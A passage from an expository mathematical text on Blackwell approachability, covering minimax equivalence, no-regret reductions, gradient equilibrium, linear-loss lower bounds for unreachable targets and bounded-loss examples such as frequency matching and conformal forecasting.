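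L_T is still well defined with infinitely many constraints, because the maximum is over a closed and bounded set of vectors. But a bound that grows with the number n of constraints, such as √((T/2) ln n) for exponential weights, becomes infinite. One remedy is to keep only n evenly spaced directions, which replaces the disc with a regular polygon around it whose corners are at distance r/cos(π/n) from the centre. With 100 directions the corners stick out of the disc by 0.05 per cent of r, and ln 100 is only about 4.6. In higher dimensions the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension, but its logarithm grows much more slowly.

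When the target already has flat sides, *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) shows that the learner can keep the average violation of every side to at most 4C√((ln n)/T), where n is the number of sides and C is the largest absolute value a constraint can take. The distance to the target can be larger than the violation of any one side. For example, the point (2, 2) violates two of the four constraints of the square with corners (±1, ±1) by 1 each, but it is √2 ≈ 1.41 away from the square. Measuring straight-line distance with constraints also requires constraints in the slanted directions at the corners.

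An unbounded target has infinite support in some directions. For the half-plane of points whose first coordinate is at most 0, the support is infinite in every direction except (1, 0). Directions with infinite support impose no constraint, so one can drop them from the list. But the support function can also take finite, arbitrarily large values, as it does for the region above a parabola, and this causes trouble for algorithms that need bounded constraints. Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, observe that one may in effect assume a bounded target, because the payoffs are bounded and the learner can discard the parts of S that no payoff reaches. The possible payoffs need not form a convex set, so it is safer to intersect S with a ball large enough to contain the nearest point of S to every possible average. This leaves all the relevant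 distances unchanged.

For other norms, only the range of v changes. For the maximum norm, v ranges over the vectors whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to at most 1. The distance from (1.2, 1.6) to the unit disc is then about 0.72, since subtracting 0.72 from both coordinates gives a point on the circle. Dann and colleagues prove the formula in this generality, and even for asymmetric distances, where the distance from x to y may differ from the distance from y to x.

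### Why the two conditions are equivalent

The distance formula also gives a quick proof that the response condition and the half-space condition are the same requirement. Let S be bounded and let v range over all vectors with |v| ≤ 1. The response condition is that for every q some p brings the distance down to 0, or in other words that

A = max over q, min over p, max over v of u_v(p, q)

equals 0. The half-space condition is that for every v a single p works against all q, or that

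B = max over v, min over p, max over q of u_v(p, q)

equals 0. Neither number can be negative, because v = 0 always contributes 0.

The proof needs the generalisation of von Neumann's theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958. It allows one to swap a minimum and a maximum when the function is convex in the minimiser's variable and concave in the maximiser's, and both variables range over closed, bounded, convex sets. Then

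A = max over q, max over v, min over p (swapping p and v, with q fixed)
= max over v, max over q, min over p (two maxima commute)
= max over v, min over p, max over q (swapping p and q, with v fixed)
= B.

Since A = B, A is 0 exactly when B is, which proves both directions. In the disc game, both equal max(ρ − 1 − r, 0).

The first swap requires the learner's action set to be convex and the payoff to be linear in p. It also requires u_v to be concave in v, which always holds because support functions are convex. The second swap requires the opponent's action set to be convex and the payoff to be linear in q. We already used the convexity of S in the distance formula.

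If the players' action sets are not convex, the response condition can hold while the half-space condition fails. Suppose both players show a coin, the payoff is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the learner wants a payoff of at most 0. If the players may not randomise, the response condition holds because the learner can match either heads or tails, but the half-space condition fails because no single move matches both. If the opponent may flip the coin, no reply brings the expected payoff below 1/2, so the response condition fails too.

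Abernethy and colleagues use Sion's theorem for one direction and a separation argument for the other. If the learner has no reply to some action q_0 that puts the payoff in S, the payoffs g(p, q_0) form a convex set disjoint from S. Some half-space then contains S but none of these payoffs, so the learner has no action that puts the payoff in that half-space against q_0.

If the minimum over p could be moved outside both maxima, the learner could commit to p before seeing q and reach the target in a single round. The minimax theorem does not allow this further swap because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the largest of several constraints is generally not concave in the opponent's action.

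### Letting a no-regret algorithm choose the constraint

The projection proof shows that the half-space condition gives a loss of order √T. Abernethy and colleagues found a second way to show this, using a low-regret algorithm as a component. In the notation used here, each round goes as follows.

1. The algorithm picks a vector v_t with |v_t| ≤ 1, and with it a constraint.
2. The learner plays an action p_t for which u_{v_t}(p_t, q) ≤ 0 against every q. The half-space condition guarantees that one exists.
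3. The opponent's action q_t becomes known. The algorithm receives the score u_{v_t}(p_t, q_t), and can compute the score that every other v would have earned.

The algorithm tries to score as high as possible, so it looks for constraints that the learner is breaking. Its regret R_T is the total score of the best fixed v minus its own total. The total score of the best fixed v is the approachability loss, by definition. The algorithm's own total is never positive, because of step 2. Hence

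L_T = R_T + [u_{v_1}(p_1, q_1) + … + u_{v_T}(p_T, q_T)] ≤ R_T.

Any algorithm with regret of order √T therefore yields a learner with loss of order √T.

A simple choice for the algorithm is gradient ascent, which Martin Zinkevich analysed for problems of this kind in 2003. Start with v_1 = 0. After each round, let x_t be the payoff and s_t the point of S furthest in the direction v_t, and move v_t by η(x_t − s_t), where η > 0 is a step size. If the result is longer than 1, shorten it to length 1. The vector x_t − s_t is the slope of the score at v_t. Since the score is concave in v, for every v

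u_v(p_t, q_t) − u_{v_t}(p_t, q_t) ≤ (x_t − s_t)·(v − v_t).

The right-hand side also controls how much closer the algorithm gets to v:

|v_{t+1} − v|² ≤ |v_t − v|² − 2η (x_t − s_t)·(v − v_t) + η²|x_t − s_t|².

Let G be the greatest possible length of x_t − s_t. Adding up the inequalities over T rounds gives R_T ≤ 1/(2η) + ηG²T/2, and setting η = 1/(G√T) makes the bound G√T. This bound does not depend on the number of constraints, so it holds even though there are infinitely many.

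In the disc game with r = 1 and ρ = 2, the payoff has length at most 3 and s_t has length at most 1, so G = 4. After 10,000 rounds, the loss is at most 400 and the average movement is within 0.04 of the disc.

The learner can do far better in this game. Suppose it always pushes the marker towards the starting point, at full strength if the marker is more than 1 away and otherwise just hard enough to return it to the start. The push reduces the marker's distance from the start by 1 or to 0. The opponent then adds at most ρ ≤ 1 + r. So if the marker was within r(t − 1) + 1 of the start before round t, it is within rt + 1 afterwards. Hence L_T is at most 1 for every T.

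The gap between 1 and 400 arises because the algorithm's guarantee also covers sequences of scores that never occur in the disc game, and because the last step drops the bracket. Rewriting the target does not contribute to the gap, since it preserves the loss exactly. The reduction gives one loss for every convex problem, a proof of a few lines, and a free choice of no-regret algorithm. It does not give the right constant, and the resulting regret problem can be much harder than the original game, as a later example shows.

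### Variants of the reduction

The original version of the reduction works directly only for cones, sets that contain every non-negative multiple of each of their points. For a cone, the support function is 0 or infinite, so it drops out of the formula. To handle another set S, Abernethy and colleagues attach an extra coordinate 1 to every payoff and aim for the cone generated by the lifted copy of S. The lift changes distances. For example, the point (1.2, 1.6) is 1 away from the unit disc, but (1, 1.2, 1.6) is only about 0.71 away from the cone above it. In general, the true distance can exceed the lifted one by a factor of up to 1 + M, where M is the length of the longest vector in S, and this factor enters their bound.

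Shimkin (2015), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, avoids the lift by working with the support function, as in the proof above. He also shows that Blackwell's own algorithm is a special case of this approach. The distance formula makes this plausible, because the v with the highest total score so far points from the nearest point of S to the average payoff, which is the direction Blackwell's learner uses.

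Sometimes S is awkward to handle even though a good reply to each q is easy to write down. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) is about such cases. The learner keeps a running total U of the differences between its payoffs and certain points of S. In each round it solves the single-score game with score U·g(p, q), which gives its own action p_t and a worst-case opponent action q*. It then works out a good reply to q*, and the payoff s_t of that reply lies in S. Whatever the opponent really does,

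U·g(p_t, q_t) ≤ min over p of U·g(p, q*) ≤ U·s_t.

So the new difference g(p_t, q_t) − s_t never has a positive component along U, and the length of U grows at most like √T, as in the projection proof. The average of the points s_t lies in S by convexity, so the average payoff approaches S. The learner never has to compute a nearest point or a value of the support function.

*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) compares the two methods. Blackwell's learner keeps the payoff behind the line that touches S in the current direction. The response-based learner keeps it behind the line that the single-score game produces, which never lies further out than the first. In the disc game with r = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the first line is at distance 1 from the origin, and the second is at distance 0.5 because the learner can hold the opponent to 0.5 in any direction.

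### What a round costs to compute

In every version, the learner must solve a single-score game in each round by finding the p that minimises the largest value of v·g(p, q) over all q. This p has a simple formula in the disc example and in the experts problem. When both players have finitely many moves, the single-score game is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

Playing well can be easier than finding out beforehand whether the target is reachable. The learner has to solve the single-score game only for the T directions that come up, whereas the half-space condition must hold in every direction. The value of that game minus the support function can have many separate peaks as v varies, so a search may miss the highest. This fits the hardness result mentioned earlier. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Approachability in repeated games*, add that when the number of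 payoff coordinates is fixed, a computer can check an approximate version of the conditions in polynomial time. In the plane, one could test a thousand evenly spaced directions.

The single-score game can itself be intractable. The learner's basic moves might be the round trips through a network that visit every node once, or the sets of nodes that touch every link. Finding the move with the smallest loss is NP-hard, but for some of these problems fast algorithms find a move whose loss is at most α times the minimum, for a known α > 1. Garber and Massalha study what a learner can guarantee with only such an algorithm.

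A learner who relies on an approximation algorithm may approach neither the target nor the target scaled up by the approximation factor α. Suppose the learner picks a number x between 1 and α, the payoff is (x, 1), and the target is the single point (1, 1). An algorithm that always returns x = α satisfies its guarantee, but the learner always gets (α, 1), while the scaled target is (α, α). If the coordinates are costs, however, (α, 1) is at least as good as (α, α). Garber and Massalha therefore assume that payoffs are non-negative and that smaller payoffs are never worse for the learner. They prove that the average payoff approaches the set of vectors that are, in every coordinate, at most α times some vector in the target set S. The distance shrinks at the usual rate 1/√T, and the method requires about T² calls to the approximation algorithm over the whole game. If the opponent's actions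 are also hard to optimise over, the scaling factor grows accordingly and the number of calls rises to about T³.

When the list of constraints is very long, as in swap regret, Dann and colleagues use linearity to avoid updating a total for every constraint. If p has n coordinates and q has m, every bilinear constraint is a weighted sum of the nm products p_i q_j, so the running totals of these products determine the total violation of every constraint. For swap regret with ten experts, the learner keeps 100 totals instead of ten billion. If the learner can quickly find the largest violation from these totals, each round takes polynomially many steps in n and m, however many constraints there are.

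### An equivalence with gradient equilibrium

In 2026 *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* added gradient equilibrium to the family. In this problem, the learner picks a point θ_t in each round, receives a vector g_t(θ_t), typically the gradient of a loss, and tries to make the average of these vectors tend to zero.

Suppose a forecaster announces an upper limit θ_t every day and wants 90 per cent of the outcomes to fall below it. Let the vector, here a single number, be 0.1 if the outcome is below the limit and −0.9 if it is not. Its average is zero exactly when 90 per cent of the outcomes have been below their limits.

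This is an approachability problem with payoff −g_t(θ_t) and the origin as the target. The payoff is not linear in θ, and again only one of the two conditions holds. The response condition fails because no limit ever makes the number 0, even if the forecaster knows the outcome. The half-space condition holds because a very high limit always gives 0.1 and a very low one always gives −0.9. The projection proof needs only the half-space condition, so the forecaster can still reach the target.

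More generally, the paper assumes that the vectors are bounded and that beyond some distance h from the origin the payoff never points further outwards. The learner can then satisfy the constraint for direction v by choosing θ = hv. If it does not know h, it can use length 2^t in round t, which is too short in at most about log₂ h rounds. Missing the required half-space in m rounds multiplies the bound on the distance in Blackwell's algorithm by only √(1 + 2m). For h = 1,000, there are about ten such rounds, and the factor is about 4.6.

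The reduction also works in the other direction. An algorithm for gradient equilibrium can choose the direction v_t in an approachability game. The learner replies as in step 2 above, and the algorithm then receives the negative of the payoff. Both conversions preserve the convergence rate up to a constant factor. Gradient descent with a fixed step size solves gradient equilibrium, so it also yields approachability and regret algorithms that don't need to know T or the size of the payoffs.

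## Games whose target cannot be reached: why the loss is linear

In the experts problem, and in the pushing game with ρ ≤ 1 + r, the learner has a good reply to every opponent action. If even one opponent action has no good reply, the loss can grow in proportion to T.

Suppose a repairer divides each working day between two customers, giving a share p of the day to the first and 1 − p to the second. The opponent picks a number q between 0 and 1, and each customer then needs a share q of the day. The repairer satisfies both if

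u1 = q − p ≤ 0 and u2 = p + q − 1 ≤ 0.

As before, only the totals count, so spare time on one day makes up for a shortfall on another. An even split works whenever q is at most 1/2. If q = 1, each customer wants the whole day. The shortfalls are then 1 − p and p, which add up to 1, so for every p at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

In the diagonal game, leaning to one side and then the other let the learner do over many rounds what it could not do in one, but that does not help here. Let P be the sum of the repairer's choices p_1, …, p_T. Against an opponent who plays q = 1 every day, the total shortfalls are T − P and P, so the larger is at least T/2. A repairer who always splits the day evenly has u1 = u2 = q − 1/2, which is at most 1/2, and so loses at most T/2 against any opponent. The best worst-case loss is therefore exactly T/2.

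This is because u1 + u2 = 2q − 1 for every p, so the repairer can gain with one customer only by losing the same amount with the other.

### Repeating one action

The same argument works for any game in which the response condition fails. Let q* be an opponent action to which the learner has no good reply, and let

δ = min over p, max over u of u(p, q*)

be the worst violation that remains after the learner's best reply. The largest violation changes continuously with p, and the learner's action set is closed and bounded, so some p attains the minimum. Since every p violates some constraint, δ is positive.

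The opponent now plays q* in every round. Each constraint is linear in p up to a constant, so

u(p_1, q*) + … + u(p_T, q*) = T · u(p̄, q*),

where p̄ is the average of p_1, …, p_T. This average is itself one of the learner's actions, because the action set is convex. It can do no better against q* than the best single action does, so

L_T = T · max over u of u(p̄, q*) ≥ δT.

This Ω(T) lower bound holds for every algorithm and every T, even if the learner knows from the start that the opponent will repeat q*. *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* (2011) contains a version for half-spaces: if the opponent has an action that puts the payoff outside a half-space whatever the learner plays, then repeating that action keeps the average payoff outside it too.

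The proof fails if the learner's available payoffs have gaps. Suppose the learner has two moves, worth −1 and 1, cannot randomise, and wants an average of 0. Every round misses by 1, but alternating between the moves gives an average of exactly 0 after every even number of rounds. Allowing mixed actions fills the gap between −1 and 1, which removes this difference between one round and many. For payoffs that are not linear, Perchet therefore assumes that the payoffs available against each opponent action form a closed, bounded and convex set.

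The target need not be convex for this half of the theorem. If the payoffs available against q* all lie outside a closed set S, so does their average. Convexity of S matters for the other half, where the learner has a good reply to every q and must turn these replies into a strategy.

### When the players roll dice

If the players draw their moves at random, the loss depends on the moves drawn. The learner could then have a smaller loss through lucky draws or by reacting to earlier ones.

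Suppose the learner loses 1 whenever the two players' coins differ. If the opponent flips a fair coin each round, the learner loses 1/2 per round on average. Over 10,000 rounds, the total loss averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A lucky learner might lose only 4,900, but no strategy makes this more likely.

With several constraints the learner has more to react to, since it can see which total is ahead. The minimax theorem settles the matter. In the single-score game where the opponent's move is fixed at q*, the learner picks p, and a second player picks which constraint to score, that second player has a best mixture. So there are non-negative weights w_u, adding up to 1, for which

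Σ w_u u(p, q*) ≥ δ for every p.

For the repairer, both weights are 1/2. The largest total violation is at least the weighted average of the totals, which rises by at least δ per round in expectation, however the learner uses past moves. The expected loss is therefore at least δT, with no term subtracted for random fluctuations.

A single run can fall short of the expectation. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits how far a sum of bounded random steps strays from the sum of their expected values, where each expectation takes the past into account. If no constraint ever exceeds C in size, then with probability at least 1 − ε

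L_T ≥ δT − C√(2T ln(1/ε)).

With C = 1, δ = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, the loss is at least about 4,700 with 99 per cent probability.

Chance can also add to the loss, but only by order √T in total. This holds even in the harder case treated in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), where several learners face one opponent who sees their mixed actions before moving. If no payoff vector is longer than G, the random draws add at most 2G/√T to the expected average distance, or 2G√T in total, which is small next to δT when T is large. In a reachable game, this contribution can be as large as the loss itself, but the loss still grows like √T.

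### Every closed convex set is approachable or excludable

To exclude a set, the opponent must keep the average payoff some fixed distance ε > 0 away from it. *Excludability and Bounded Computational Capacity Strategies* (Lehrer and Solan, 2003) makes explicit that the opponent must do this uniformly. For every η > 0 there is a round N such that, against any learner, the probability that the average payoff ever comes within ε of the set after round N is less than η.

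Repeating q* meets this definition. Lehrer and Solan write H(q) for the set of expected payoffs available to the learner when the opponent plays q. While the opponent repeats q*, the average of the expected payoffs stays in H(q*), which lies at some distance D > 0 from the target. Let ε = D/2. The realised average can then come within ε of the target only if it differs from the average of the expected payoffs by at least D/2. By the Hoeffding–Azuma bound, the probability of this shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the probabilities for all rounds after N add up to less than η once N is large enough. The bound does not depend on the learner's strategy, so the same N works for every strategy.

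An opponent with no memory can therefore exclude any closed convex set that fails the response condition. By the half-space condition, such a set lies in some half-space that the learner cannot reach either, and the weights w_u give such a half-space. For the repairer, it is u1 + u2 ≤ 0, which means that the customers together need no more than a day's work.

### The slope δ*

The opponent will choose the action that hurts most. Define

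δ* = max over q, min over p, max over u of u(p, q).

The response condition holds exactly when δ* ≤ 0. When δ* > 0, an opponent who repeats the maximising q forces L_T ≥ δ*T, so we can call δ* the slope of the game.

The learner can nearly match this. Replace each constraint u ≤ 0 by the weaker u ≤ δ*. By the definition of δ*, the learner has a reply to every q that satisfies all the weaker constraints, so the relaxed target is reachable and some algorithm keeps each total of u − δ* below C√T. Adding back δ* for each of the T rounds gives

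δ*T ≤ best worst-case L_T ≤ δ*T + C√T.

If all constraints are relaxed equally, no smaller relaxation is reachable. In *Approachability in Unknown Games*, Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2016) use the same formula for the smallest expansion of a target that the learner can approach, but with distance to the target in place of the worst constraint.

When the payoff is a single number and the learner wants it to be at most c, where c is less than the game's value v, the slope is v − c. The game in the payment table at the start has value 3/2, so a learner who aims to pay at most 1 per round must expect to overshoot by 1/2 per round.

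The constraints need not be relaxed equally. If the repairer may fall short by a per day with the first customer and by b per day with the second, the target is reachable whenever a + b ≥ 1. The slope corresponds to a = b = 1/2, but the repairer could instead promise the first customer a shortfall of at most 0.2 per day and leave the second with up to 0.8.

### Playing without knowing the slope

The learner does not have to compute δ* first. When a no-regret algorithm picks the constraint (or weighted average of constraints) that the learner defends in each round, L_T equals the algorithm's regret R_T plus its total score, which is never positive in a reachable game. In an unreachable one, the swap of minimum and maximum that proved the two conditions equivalent shows that the learner can hold each score at or below δ*. Hence

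L_T ≤ R_T + δ*T,

and the algorithm that handles reachable targets works here without any change. With n constraints of size at most C, exponential weights gives R_T ≤ C√(2T ln n).

Perchet proves the corresponding result for Blackwell's strategy. If the average payoff lies outside the enlarged target, the nearest point of that target lies on the segment from the average to the nearest point of the original target. The direction from the nearest point to the average is therefore the same for both targets, and so is the learner's action. Mannor and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the NP-hardness of deciding whether a target is reachable. The strategy never produces the value of δ*, and a small final loss may only mean that the opponent played badly.

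### The pushing game beyond its threshold

In the pushing game, the learner cannot hold the marker within about rT of its start once the opponent's strength ρ exceeds 1 + r. An opponent who pushes in the same direction at full strength in every round moves the marker by at least ρ − 1 per round, even if the learner always pushes straight back. After T rounds the marker is at least (ρ − 1)T away, so

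L_T ≥ (ρ − 1 − r)T.

The learner's best defence is again to push towards the start. The same round-by-round argument as for smaller ρ shows that the distance after t rounds is at most (ρ − 1)t + 1, so the loss is at most (ρ − 1 − r)T + 1, and the slope is ρ − 1 − r.

With r = 1 and ρ = 2.5, an opponent can drive the marker at least 150 from the start in 100 rounds, which exceeds the original limit of 100. The learner can keep the marker within 151 of the start. The relaxed target is a disc of radius ρ − 1 = 1.5, the smallest disc around the origin that the learner can reach.

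### Opponents who do less than their worst

The slope of 0.5 applies to the worst opponent. If the repairer's customers never need more than 0.7 of a day each, an even split falls short by at most 0.2 per day. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* formalises this sort of gain. An opponent is Q-restricted if the average distance of its actions to a convex set Q tends to 0, and the learner tries to approach a set that depends on Q without knowing Q in advance.

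A more ambitious learner would like to do as well as if it had known the opponent's average action all along. Mannor and colleagues show that this is impossible in general. In their example each pair of moves produces two costs:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays Top** | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| **Learner plays Bottom** | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |

The loss is the larger of the two total costs, as if both limits were 0. If the opponent always plays Left, Top costs 4 per round and any weight on Bottom raises the second cost, so the loss grows by 4 per round. If the opponent mixes Left and Right evenly, Bottom costs only 2.5 per round.

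Suppose the opponent plays Left for the first half of the game and Right for the second. A learner who wants to guarantee an average of 4 must play Top throughout the first half, because the opponent might never switch. Left and Right come up equally often, so always playing Bottom would have given an average of 2.5. But the learner's first cost is 3 per round in the first half and at least 4 per round in the second, so its average is at least 3.5. Always playing Top gives exactly 3.5. The learner can thus average less than the slope against such an opponent, but it cannot match the best average in hindsight.

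Mannor and colleagues also drop the assumption that the learner knows the payoff function. Their learner divides the game into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … rounds and starts a fresh no-regret algorithm in each. The algorithm tries to reduce the current gap between the total payoff and what the best replies to each past block would have brought. The average payoff still comes within order T^(−1/4) of the smallest reachable expansion of the target, so the total loss exceeds its linear part by at most order T^(3/4), compared with √T for a learner who knows the game.

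### How long before the difference shows

The dichotomy is about long games. Ask a learner to beat the better of two experts by 0.01 per round, which adds 0.01 to both regret constraints:

u1 = p·q − q1 + 0.01 ≤ 0 and u2 = p·q − q2 + 0.01 ≤ 0.

A weighted average of two losses is never below the smaller one, so the learner has no good reply to any q at all. The best reply puts all the weight on the better expert and misses by 0.01. The slope is therefore 0.01, and on every sequence of losses

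L_T = regret + 0.01T.

Cover found that the best guarantee for the regret is close to √(T/(2π)), so the best worst-case loss splits into two parts. The last column gives the factor by which the loss grows when the game becomes four times as long. This factor would be 2 for a loss of order √T and 4 for a linear loss.

| Rounds T | Regret part | 0.01T | Total loss | Loss per round | Growth from T to 4T |
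|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.050 | 2.4 |
| 2,500 | 19.9 | 25 | 44.9 | 0.018 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 39.9 | 100 | 139.9 | 0.014 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 398.9 | 10,000 | 10,398.9 | 0.010 | 3.9 |

After 100 rounds, most of the loss is ordinary regret, so it looks much like the loss in a game whose target can be reached. After 2,500 rounds, the regret and the linear part of the loss are of similar size. After a million rounds, regret is 4 per cent of the total, and the loss per round has almost stopped falling.

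The two terms of a loss c√T + δT are equal when T = (c/δ)². With δ = 0.01, this is about 1,600 rounds for Cover's algorithm, where c ≈ 0.4, and 10,000 for regret matching, whose regret an opponent can drive close to √T. For exponential weights with n experts it is (ln n)/(2δ²), or about 34,500 rounds with 1,000 experts. Apart from constants, the crossover grows like 1/δ², so when δ is ten times smaller, the linear term takes a hundred times as long to match the √T term.

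The same comparison applies to detecting a small bias in a coin. Over T tosses, chance moves the total by about √T and a bias of δ per toss moves it by δT, so the bias is detectable only once δT exceeds √T.

In a game of fixed length, an unreachable target can therefore give a loss of the same order as a reachable one. If δ* is at most 1/√T, the linear part δ*T is at most √T, so the learner's loss is at most (C + 1)√T. For example, a delivery firm that plans for a year of 365 days has 1/√T ≈ 0.05. If its violations are on a scale from 0 to 1, it may do nearly as well with a target that it misses by 0.01 a day as with one that it can reach.

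The linear term takes over sooner when the loss in the reachable version of a game grows more slowly than √T. In the pushing game with r = 1, the learner's loss is at most 1 for ρ = 2 and at most 0.01T + 1 for ρ = 2.01. The linear term catches up with the constant after 100 rounds, compared with at least 1,600 rounds in the experts problem with the same slope. If the repairer splits every day evenly and each customer needs 0.51 of a day, the loss is 0.01T from the first day, with no other term.

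## Games where the loss stays bounded: √T is a ceiling for reachable targets

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that the loss in a reachable game grows no faster than √T. A coin-flipping opponent makes the loss grow that fast in the experts problem, but the loss is far smaller in many other reachable games.

### Matching a frequency

Every day a baker buys p sacks of flour and customers use up q sacks, where p and q lie between 0 and 1. The baker chooses p before seeing q and wants purchases and use to agree in the long run:

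u1 = p − q ≤ 0 and u2 = q − p ≤ 0.

This is the diagonal game written as constraints. Let D be total purchases minus total use so far. The approachability loss is the size of D.

As an earlier section showed, no fixed p works, but copying yesterday's q keeps the loss at most 1. Buying nothing when D is positive and a full sack otherwise is cruder, since it uses only the moves 0 and 1, but it does equally well.

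To check this, suppose D is between −1 and 1 at the start of a day, as it is on the first day, when D = 0.

- If D > 0, the baker plays p = 0 and D falls by q. It ends no higher than it was and at most 1 lower, so it lies between −1 and 1.
- If D ≤ 0, the baker plays p = 1 and D rises by 1 − q. It ends no lower than it was and at most 1 higher, so again it lies between −1 and 1.

Hence L_T ≤ 1 for every T. Here is a run of six days.

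| Day | D before | p | q | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A baker who can buy part of a sack does slightly better with p = 1/2 − D. The new D is then 1/2 − q, so its size is never more than 1/2. No rule can guarantee a smaller loss, because on the last day the opponent can choose q = 0 or q = 1. The two resulting values of D differ by 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more in size. The best worst-case loss is therefore exactly 1/2 for every T, and the rate constant is 0.

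A customer who flips a coin causes no lasting loss in this game. Each flip shifts D at random, but the baker sees the result and corrects for it the next day. In the experts problem, no choice of weights can make this correction when a fair coin decides the outcomes.

### Sideways payoffs

In the proof for regret matching, each payoff was at right angles to the line back to the target, and T such steps led √T away. The baker's total is a single number, so it cannot move sideways. Whenever D is positive, the next payoff is negative or zero, so at worst the total overshoots the target. In every reachable game with one number per round and a single point as target, the total likewise never gets further from the target than the size of one payoff.

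With several coordinates, the learner can still hold the total in place if it can push back hard enough. Suppose the target is the origin, no payoff is longer than G, and for every direction the learner has an action that moves the total back by at least δ > 0 whatever the opponent does. If r is the total so far and u the next payoff, then

|r + u|² = |r|² + 2 r·u + |u|² ≤ |r|² − 2δ|r| + G².

The total cannot get longer once its length exceeds G²/(2δ), so the loss never exceeds G²/(2δ) + G.

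In *Attainability in Repeated Games with Vector Payoffs*, Bauso, Lehrer and colleagues (2012) study total payoffs instead of averages in continuous-time games. They prove that the learner can bring the total to any chosen point and keep it there if and only if the learner can force the total to move at a positive speed in every direction. Their motivating example is a distributor with two warehouses. Vendors order up to 2 units from each warehouse per unit of time, or return up to 3. The distributor can ship up to 5 units to or from each warehouse, and up to 5 between them. Since 5 exceeds both 2 and 3, the distributor can reach and hold any stock level.

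Room to spare in the target has the same effect. Let a learner with two experts fall behind the better one by 0.01 per round without penalty. Then L_T equals the regret minus 0.01T, and Cover's algorithm gives

L_T ≤ √(T/(2π)) + 0.5 − 0.01T.

The right-hand side peaks at about 4.5 near round 400 and is negative from about round 1,700. Demanding 0.01 less than is possible removes the loss altogether, after about as many rounds as demanding 0.01 more took to make it linear in the last section.

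### Forecasts that must be right nine times in ten

A practical problem in statistics resembles frequency matching. Every day, a forecaster issues a range for tomorrow's outcome and wants 90 per cent of the outcomes to fall inside. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* treats this as a repeated game.

The baker's rule solves this. The forecaster issues the empty range when coverage so far is above 90 per cent, and the widest possible range otherwise. The number of hits minus 0.9 times the number of days falls by 0.9 with each empty range and rises by 0.1 with each widest range, so it always stays between −0.9 and 0.1. These forecasts are worthless, so *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* scores the average length of the ranges as well as the coverage, two criteria that conflict.

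A gentler method also keeps the error bounded. Take the forecaster from the gradient-equilibrium example, who announces only an upper limit, and let outcomes lie between 0 and B. With a fixed step η, the forecaster lowers the limit by 0.1η after each outcome below it and raises it by 0.9η after each miss. After T days, the limit has changed by η × (misses − 0.1T) in total. The limit can only fall when it is above B and only rise when it is below 0, so its total change is at most B + η. The number of misses is therefore within 1 + B/η of 0.1T. With η = B/10, a forecaster who aims for 1,000 misses in 10,000 days has between 989 and 1,011. This is gradient descent with a constant step, which *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* describes as the canonical algorithm for gradient equilibrium.

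### A safe action that the reduction ignores

The next game is even easier for the learner, yet the reduction to a no-regret algorithm gives a guarantee of order √T. Dann and colleagues take n experts and add one more move that no constraint mentions. The constraints are

u_i = p_1(q_1 − q_i) + … + p_n(q_n − q_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, n.

Regret is measured only for the weight that the learner places on experts, so a learner who always puts all its weight on the extra move has u_i = 0 in every round and a loss of 0 for every T.

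In the reduction, an algorithm picks a weighted average of the constraints in each round, and its regret bounds the learner's loss. On its own, this regret problem lets the opponent submit any p and q, including a p that no sensible learner would play. With n = 2, the opponent can always submit equal weights on the two experts and flip a fair coin in each round to set the losses to (1, 0) or (0, 1). One constraint is then 1/2 and the other −1/2, and the algorithm cannot predict which. Its expected score is 0, while the better constraint in hindsight scores about 0.4√T on average. With n experts, the regret is of order √(T ln n).

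So the rate constant is 0 for the original game but nonzero for the regret problem. Dann and colleagues conclude that, in general, no constant factor relates the two rate constants. The reduction still gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be far too large.

In each round, the reduction lets the learner play any reply that satisfies the algorithm's current constraint, and the learner's loss depends on which one it picks. The safe move always satisfies the constraint and gives a loss of 0. Copying the algorithm's weights v onto the experts also satisfies it, because the weighted constraint is then v·q − v·q = 0. A learner who does this is playing the ordinary experts problem and can lose 0.4√T or more.

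Dann and colleagues also give an example with no perfect move, since a game that has one might be considered a degenerate case. The learner can divide its weight among all the experts in two groups. Each group has its own regret constraints, which compare only the experts within it, and the first group's constraints are multiplied by a small factor ε. Wherever the learner puts its weight, the opponent can make another expert in the same group better, so no fixed action is safe.

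The learner can ignore the second group and run a good algorithm on the first. (One line of the published proof omits the factor ε from its bound on the resulting loss. The conclusion requires that factor, and the construction supplies it.) But the regret problem still contains the second group at full size. With two experts in each group, ε = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, Cover's algorithm on the first group loses at most 0.4, while the opponent can force a regret of about 40. Shrinking ε makes the ratio of regret to loss arbitrarily large.

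### An exact translation into a wider kind of regret

To avoid this waste, Dann and colleagues generalize regret. In each round of a regret problem, the learner picks a vector x, receives a loss vector ℓ and incurs the loss x·ℓ. It competes with a list of maps φ, where φ(x) is what the learner would have played under φ. The regret against φ is the sum of x·ℓ − φ(x)·ℓ over all rounds.

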